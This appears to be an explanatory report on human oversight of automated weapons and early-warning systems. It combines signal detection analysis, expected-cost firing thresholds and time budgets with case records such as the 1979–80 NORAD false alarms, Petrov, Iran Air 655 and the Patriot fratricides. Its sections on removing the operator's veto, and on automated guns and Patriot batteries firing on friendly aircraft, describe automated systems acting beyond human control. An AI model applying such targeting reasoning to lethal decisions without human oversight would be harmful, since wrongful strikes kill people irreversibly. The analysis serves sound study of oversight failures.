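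An operator is likely to share a detector's mistakes when both rely on the same data. Suppose a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is descending fast. The detector flags it because of its speed, course and missing signal, and an operator who reads the same three facts on a screen will probably agree. An operator who calls air traffic control or looks through a camera has independent evidence and may catch the mistake. Knowledge that the detector lacks can also help. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a satellite warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve more than a handful of missiles. Civilian workers can have such knowledge too. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child-welfare call screeners followed a risk tool less often when the score on their screens was wrong.

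More checks help only if they are independent. A second operator who is as good as the first but uses a different source of information would raise the chance from 48% to 90%. If the second operator looked at the first one's screen and agreed, the chance would stay at 48%, although the log would show two approvals.

People can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but it engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos does not explain why the reports agreed, but soldiers who have heard that the enemy is approaching and then see figures on a smoky ridge are not giving fully independent evidence. Ramos thinks software that looked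 for contradictions between sensors might have helped, so the second opinion need not always come from a person.

### Sensitivity and the threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell threats from other objects and how readily the observer reports a threat. Psychologists apply it to people and engineers to machines. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that it can also measure how people and machines perform together.

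The theory assumes that hostile and harmless contacts produce overlapping ranges of scores. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of judging anger from a scowl, which may only mean the person is concentrating. In the simplest version, the scores form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms, but only better information increases *d*′.

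The detector's 99% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate correspond to a *d*′ of about 4.65. If its engineers raise the threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless contacts, it will still catch about 94% of hostile ones. This is almost exactly what the independent operator achieved, but without the delay of a human check.

One reason to want the operator anyway is that combining the operator's evidence with the detector's score would use information that a yes-or-no check discards. The operator's own *d*′ is about 2.93, so the combined sensitivity would be √(4.65² + 2.93²), or about 5.5. The pair could then catch about 99% of hostile contacts at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate. In practice, the operator should demand strong evidence to approve a weak flag or reject a strong one.

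The other reason is that real errors do not follow neat bell curves. A higher threshold removes false alarms with middling scores, but not one in which a classifier scores a field ambulance as a near-certain rocket launcher. A person with a camera could recognise the ambulance at once.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used signal detection theory to calculate how much an operator affects what an autonomous weapon does. In their model, the operator can overrule the machine's label either way. They define the operator's causal responsibility as

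H(Z, given Y) / H(Z)

where Z is whether the weapon fires, Y is the machine's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about firing that remains once the label is known. It is 0 if the label always settles the outcome and 1 if the label has no bearing on it.

When the machine's *d*′ was more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. These operators had full authority and used their information perfectly, and they deferred to the machine because doing so was rational. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that the operator may take the blame for outcomes he or she barely influenced.

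However, the ratio measures the operator's influence rather than its benefit, so an operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 1. The model also assumes that the machine's sensitivity is constant and known to the operator, and brittleness undermines both assumptions.

### When to fire

Whether a 48% chance of hostility justifies an attack depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_false the cost of attacking a harmless one, and C_miss the cost of sparing a hostile one. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice if

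*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan derives a more general version of this rule. In the radar example, firing on an unchecked flag makes sense only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. After the independent check, a miss needs to be only slightly worse than a false alarm, and after the check by the operator who shares the detector's errors, about five times as bad.

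Suppose a missile would kill all 300 people on a warship, but the contact may be an airliner carrying 150. If every life counts equally, the captain should fire when *p* exceeds 150/450, or 33%. The captain should hold fire on the detector's alarm alone but shoot after the independent check, even though the contact is still slightly more likely to be harmless. If a hit would kill only 30 of the crew on average, the threshold rises to 83% and the captain should hold fire in both cases. If the contact can only be a missile or a bird, a false alarm wastes one interceptor and the threshold is close to zero.

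Elkan accepts that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The bank can apologise and unblock the card, but an attack is irreversible. The laws of war also require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, which is a different duty from minimising total losses. The rule is still useful because whoever sets the threshold must state how many wrongful deaths they would accept to prevent a miss.

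The person who sets the machine's threshold is often an engineer and not the captain who uses it. Douer and Meyer found that when the engineer and the operator value mistakes very differently, a rational operator relies less on the machine, even if it is much more sensitive than the operator. With a machine three times as sensitive, the operator's responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once their thresholds differed more than tenfold.

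The rule also requires a true probability, and a classifier's confidence score may not be one. It offers only two choices, but a captain with time to spare can also wait and find out more.

### The time budget

A missile that the radar first detects at 20 km arrives in about 67 seconds if it flies at 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, and in about 22 seconds at 900 m/s. Suppose the radar needs four seconds to establish a reliable track, the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away, and the ship's interceptor takes five seconds to fly that far. That leaves the crew about 41 seconds to check the slower missile and decide whether to fire, and about 8 seconds for the faster one. Leaving time for a second shot in case the first misses would reduce both figures.

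Crews have worked within such limits. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney said that responding to a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, the crew had to confirm that the missile was inbound and within reach, and that nobody was on the open deck. The ship engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in a deployment of almost eight months, so a trained crew can take part in a very fast defence. But the commander would not discuss the weapons used, and the figures do not show how much the software decided.

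The time available can be even shorter. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A missile travelling at 300 m/s would cover that distance in about six seconds. The official who confirmed the incident declined to explain why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons, so the incident is not evidence that a human decision caused the delay.

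In a saturation attack, the enemy fires many missiles at once, and the crew must divide its time between them. If eight of the faster missiles arrive together and one operator checks them in turn, the operator has one second for each instead of eight. The enemy can add cheap decoys to lengthen the queue. More operators can share the work, but they must agree on who is handling which missile. Attacks in the Red Sea were often more spread out. On one day in December 2023, the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes.

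An operator with one second per missile still formally has a veto. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a weapon counts as under human control if its operator has only a "very restricted time" to stop an attack. The arithmetic above suggests that it doesn't, because one second isn't long enough to get independent information, and without that the operator can do little except repeat the detector's judgement.

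### The case for removing the veto

Supporters of full autonomy argue that a person who can't help should not be able to cause delay. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a U.S. Navy commander, opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. Its Aegis system could have defended the ship automatically, but the crew had set the system to wait for permission, as was normal in peacetime. Supersonic missiles hit the ship within five seconds of the call to battle stations. Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume that there will be time for it and that it is better than the machine's.

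Pentagon officials have made the same case for defence against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told senators that an interceptor in space might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys and several warheads (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). Michael had argued earlier that a human operator might not be able to tell the targets apart by eye, and that an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space", according to SecurityWeek. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, says defence against massed missile attacks needs command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management,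 former DOD official says*).

Jamming strengthens the argument, because an enemy who cuts the radio link disarms any drone that may attack only with an operator's approval. Delay can also cause deaths that nobody attributes to the veto. In the radar example, the operator's check lets five more hostile contacts through out of every 100, even with unlimited time. If each one hits a ship or an apartment block, the check has led to many deaths. Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at many critical tasks, including telling combatants from civilians, and warn that operators with little to contribute may interfere more than they should.

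### Where the speed argument applies

Most of these examples involve an incoming missile over the sea or in space, with few civilians nearby, so they do not support removing the veto from a drone that searches farmland for rocket launchers. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Targets are clearly harder to identify in a street full of rubble and civilians than in an empty sky, but Ramos's claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement on the ground goes further than the evidence.

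The value of the check also depends on the base rate of hostile contacts. In the original example, where one contact in 1,000 is hostile, the independent operator prevents about 180 false attacks for every extra miss. During a missile attack, perhaps one contact in ten is hostile. A flag is then correct about 92% of the time without any check, and the same operator prevents fewer than two false attacks for every extra miss. If each miss could sink a ship, the crew would be better off without the check. The veto is therefore most valuable when threats are rare, when there is usually also more time to use it.

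Often there is much more time. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship crossing the line. A cargo ship at 15 knots takes about 43 minutes to cover 20 km. In that time its captain could change course or the two governments could talk, and the Americans would gain almost nothing from a weapon that fired sooner.

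Where time is short, limits set in advance can replace part of the veto. Aegis crews write what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which are if-then rules about a contact's position, speed, course and response to identification friend or foe (IFF). A crew could restrict automatic fire to very fast objects that are heading for the ship and do not answer the IFF query. If such limits excluded 99% of the harmless contacts in the example and none of the hostile ones, about 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the detector still wrongly flags only 1% of the remaining harmless contacts, which are the ones that most resemble missiles. Montgomery also reports that Aegis operators distrust the automatic mode partly because they do not understand how their own statements interact.

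Limits help less against jamming. A drone that loses contact can return to base or keep circling, which is a sensible rule if the only loss is a missed opportunity to attack. But if the drone was searching for a launcher that goes on to bombard a town, people in the town suffer because the drone didn't attack.

The hardest case is the one in Montgomery's story, where a fast missile appears after months of peace. Threats are rare, so most alarms are false, but a crew that waits for proof may lose the ship. Leaving the system on automatic throughout the voyage would expose every airliner and friendly aircraft along the route to its false alarms, and Montgomery acknowledges that an accidental launch near Chinese bases could start a conflict.

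A commander can deal with some of this by deciding beforehand when to give up the veto. Aegis ships have a physical key for this, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers. The commander can spend hours judging whether an attack is likely and can draw on intelligence that the radar doesn't have, so this is a better use of a person than a one-second glance at a screen. But if the commander misjudges, the wrong rule applies to every contact. In Iraq in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews followed a largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks while many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended more operator control, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Army no longer uses the Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire.

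## Case records: false alarms in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches. They do not choose targets or fire anything, so they resemble decision-support systems more than autonomous weapons. Their false alarms are useful cases because people had minutes to check whether a warning was real, and declassified papers record what many of those people did.

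### How the American system worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two U.S. senators, describes the warning system of that time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, then ground radars tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data. It sent the results to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. All three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so they could check NORAD's results. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

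Officers assessed alarms in up to three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and began steps to protect aircraft and command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in the same period. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

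### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The attack was a simulation for testing the computers, and it had entered the live warning system. The simulation looked convincing, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as showing a full-scale attack aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

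In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Within a minute, Brown wrote, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though a short chronology, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes. Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters, and President Carter's airborne command post took off without him.

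Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

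Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). Brown had already told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more in March 1980. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day someone at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. That time the organisers had told everyone about the test 72 hours in advance and a general was watching, so those involved recognised the error at once.

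### June 1980: a chip that wrote 2s

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, using the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began turning some of the zeros into 2s. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, gives the timing of the longer alarm on 3 June.

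| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200. |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles. |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert. |

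SAC's officers phoned NORAD. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, but NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

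The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggered standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software change meant to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A White House aide's memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat assessment conference, although Congress's auditors later listed it as one.

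Sources disagree on the date of the most alarming story from these months. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounted that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, and that the reported number of missiles soon grew to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back, and was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places the call in November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits that date. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200.

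### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command at the centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, then four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

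Petrov said he judged the alarm false partly because his briefings had described an American attack as massive, and five missiles were too few. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service in 1982 before it was fully ready and whose software he helped to maintain. Ground radars showed nothing, but according to Physics Today they would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so this was weak evidence at first. The small number of missiles was not conclusive either, since the Americans might not have attacked in the way Soviet planners expected. Petrov called his decision partly an educated guess.

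Petrov could not launch anything. The alarm went automatically to the General Staff, and there were at least three levels of command above his centre. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, and had no working plan to launch on warning alone. If every level had believed the satellite warning, Soviet leaders could have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, but the missiles would still have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov's report could influence the people making these decisions, but nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack, only weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner.

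The popular version gives Petrov more power than he had. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, which is hard to reconcile with an automatic alert. Keating presents him as the person many people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop, but his authority was closer to that of an adviser with access to the machine's data than an operator with a veto.

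### How people recognised the errors

In the American cases, the best evidence usually came from a second sensor. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The duty officer considered raising the alarm to a higher level but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track. NORAD's stated confidence, like a classifier's score, did not rule out the possibility that the system had misidentified the object.

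In June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both showed missiles, but they were not independent confirmation because the same NORAD equipment fed both. The command posts could detect the error because they also received satellite and radar data that did not pass through that equipment.

Officers could also ask whether the reported attack made sense. In June 1978 the PARCS radar, designed to detect missiles late in flight, appeared to report an attack before other sensors had detected anything. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, judged an attack very unlikely from the start for this reason. NORAD traced the alarm to a computer mistake within seven minutes.

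In 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a missile attack. By later accounts, officers at NORAD doubted the report partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York at the time. Such political reasoning can also be dangerous, because it makes a false alarm more believable in a crisis. In September 1983, when US-Soviet relations were very bad, Petrov had little political reason to dismiss the warning.

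In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast and thought it might be a missile launched from a submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, but several more minutes of tracking corrected the mistake by showing that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

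The Americans also changed their procedures after June 1980. Previously, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under the new orders, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors.

Doubt about the machine is a less dependable safeguard. It served Petrov well, but each false alarm increases doubt about the next alarm, which may be real. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

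### A record made up of false alarms

None of these systems ever faced a real attack, so an officer who rejected every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record. The cases therefore show that people caught false alarms, but not whether they would have recognised a true one. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still sorting out erroneous data.

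The record also includes only alarms that did not lead to nuclear war. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, uses a series of close calls to challenge the common view that deterrence has worked. It lists 13 cases since 1962, not all of them false alarms, according to the Taipei Times (2014). If the 13 were independent and equally dangerous, the calculation used for a weapon's clean test record would allow a chance of up to about one in five that each would end in nuclear use. Even that upper bound is too low, because if one case had led to a full-scale war, there might have been nobody to compile the list.

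Secrecy and missing records hide an unknown number of other cases. NORAD kept no records of false data from equipment faults before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and it became public only in the early 1990s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo on the June 1980 alarms, remained classified until January 2025, and the government still withholds part of it. The cases that become public are likely to be the most dramatic. Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals, often disobeying protocol, "saved the day" on several occasions, but the American officers of 1979 and 1980 mostly caught the errors by following protocol.

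None of these alarms involved machine learning. The faulty chip produced numbers absurd enough to reveal the error, whereas a classifier's mistake can look plausible. The simulated attack of 1979 also looked plausible, but officers caught it by checking the sensors. Petrov's alarm most resembles the brittleness of machine-learning systems, since the software misread an unusual combination of sunlight and cloud. The people in all these cases had several minutes and could take reversible precautions, such as starting a bomber's engines. The crew of an air defence weapon may have only seconds and cannot reverse a shot.

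### Did the safeguards work, or nearly fail?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irreversible reaction. The bombers never took off, and sending them to attack would have required many more decisions by senior military and civilian leaders. Brown had drawn a similar conclusion from the 1979 alarm.

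Scott Sagan, who examined these incidents in his book *The Limits of Safety*, was much less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same alarms could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible in March 1980. Nine days after the mistake with the switch in Australia, a Soviet submarine exercise in the Pacific included a real launch whose possible paths seemed to threaten North America, and officers called a threat assessment conference. If test data had appeared on the screens that evening, the sensors would have been detecting a real launch at the same time.

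Sagan also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for failures of design and organisation. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found evidence for this. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the alarms to poor procedures and inadequate checks on outgoing messages. NORAD had been testing software on the live warning system, and stopped only after building a separate test centre for $16 million. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

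The senators were probably right that those particular alarms did not come close to causing a war, since the check against the sensors caught every one. But that is limited evidence for trusting the system in a crisis, and the failed fixes of March and June 1980 support Sagan's doubts about how well the organisation learned. The precautions also carried a risk, because Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own. When reporters raised this in 1980, a defense official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

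Odom wanted to reduce the pressure to decide quickly. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the June alarms, he called for command posts that could survive a large attack, so that the president would not have to respond in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Leaders could then wait for a reading from a second sensor, or for proof that a missile had landed. This remedy is expensive, and it works only for a country that can still respond after a first strike.

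## Case records: air defence weapons that fired on the wrong target

Air defence crews usually have less time to question a warning than the officers who caught the false nuclear alarms. In the cases below, a weapon hit or narrowly missed something its commander did not mean to attack. Investigators tried to establish what the automation and the crew each did, and why nobody stopped the shot. None of these weapons is known to have used a learned classifier to choose its target.

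### Iran Air 655: accurate data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The plane was climbing along a commercial route when the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, seven minutes after take-off. All 290 people on board died.

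The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers that track contacts and guide missiles. Aegis can fire automatically in some settings, but the captain, Will Rogers, authorised this shot. Navy investigators found from the system's recordings that Aegis had accurately tracked the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification (IFF) code. Yet several people in the combat information centre, the room where sailors watch the screens and advise the captain, believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

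The mistake seems to have begun with a sailor who reported a military IFF code. His equipment was probably still receiving signals from the area around the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. After hearing "F-14", some of the crew reported that the contact was descending while their own instruments showed it climbing. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so the sailors had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. Investigators thought that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read the data.

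The ship would not fire without Rogers's permission, and he had under four minutes to decide. One officer said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but Rogers's ship still fired. Most of the warnings to the airliner went out on a military frequency it could not receive.

An article on The Cove argues that Aegis was set to the wrong level of automation because of a misjudgement about whether the ship was in a conflict or only in competition. That misjudgement may explain why the crew was so ready to see an attack, but the automation had the aircraft's altitude and code right. Whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rule. With a rule written for low, fast missiles, it would have ignored the airliner, but with a rule to fire on any unidentified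 aircraft within 20 miles, it might have fired sooner than Rogers did.

### Three accidents with guns

The Phalanx is a warship's last defence against missiles, a 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode, its computer selects objects whose speed and course suggest an attack on the ship and fires at them. The crew can stop it, but the gun fires at least 100 rounds in two seconds.

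In February 1991 an Iraqi missile flew towards the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that create a false radar target. The frigate USS Jarrett, a few miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the Pentagon's account, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died. The Jarrett's crew had no time to intervene once the gun began firing.

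During a Pacific exercise in June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri mistakenly shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx gun while the aircraft was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's reach. The officer could have waited, so the failed safeguard was the officer's judgement about when to hand over to the machine.

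The third accident happened at a South African training range in October 2007. During a live-fire exercise, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers. Early press reports suspected its software, but a military inquiry blamed a small pin that had sheared in the mechanism that turned the gun. If the inquiry was right, the gun did not select anyone as a target. The accident would then be weak evidence about whether to trust a machine's choice of targets, and the common description of it as a killer robot running amok would be wrong. Either way, nobody could stop the gun before it hit the soldiers beside it.

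### How the Patriot came to fire by itself

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. Soldiers in a control station see icons that, according to MIT Technology Review, show the computer's conclusions. The system also sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries to aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in both modes.

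John Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot's engineers adapted Safeguard's logic for a weapon that works much lower, among friendly aircraft and radar contacts that are hard to identify. Hawley found in early studies that the logic was too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded the Patriot in 1984.

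That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and urged caution in using the automatic mode, without success. After the next war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

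The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

### The Tornado: a label that carried permission to fire

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. As the Defense Science Board explains, Patriot batteries had no general air defence role in the war but were allowed to defend themselves against such missiles. Because of the wrong classification, the crew could therefore fire without asking anyone.

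A British board of inquiry examined why the Patriot mislabelled the Tornado and why nobody corrected the label. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending towards the battery could meet them. The crew sent an IFF query and received no reply. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports a further finding that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they had little information about what else was flying.

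The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believed the computer's label had good reason not to wait, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been coming straight at them. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms.

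The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

### The F/A-18: a safeguard that fired the missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the Patriot computers in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire. This seems a sensible way to require crews to approve a launch rather than rely on them to veto it. However, it worked only if everyone remembered that the system could fire automatically once a launcher came off standby.

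In early April, according to Hawley, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile, but found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

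A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, cited by Brookings, gives a different account, in which the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The two accounts are hard to reconcile. In Hawley's, nobody decided to fire, and the remedy is a control that cannot be misunderstood. In the other, the operator accepted the machine's recommendation too readily, which calls for better training and a separate source of information. Hawley led the Army's human-factors study, and Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, had briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot's performance, so both were close to the evidence. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

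The crew could still have aborted the interceptor. An Army board of inquiry thought they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and doubted that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. As far as they could tell, they had fired at a ballistic missile, so they had no reason to abort.

### What the Army had taught its crews

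*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces both shootdowns to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct these faults in later software, and information about them did not reach training courses or operating procedures. Crews absorbed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and investigators criticised its training as "rote drills".

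In these conditions the operator's veto was mostly nominal. Hawley observes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with "a warm body" at the controls. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the underlying problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even a well-trained person finds it hard to stay alert through the boredom and then understand the situation within the minute.

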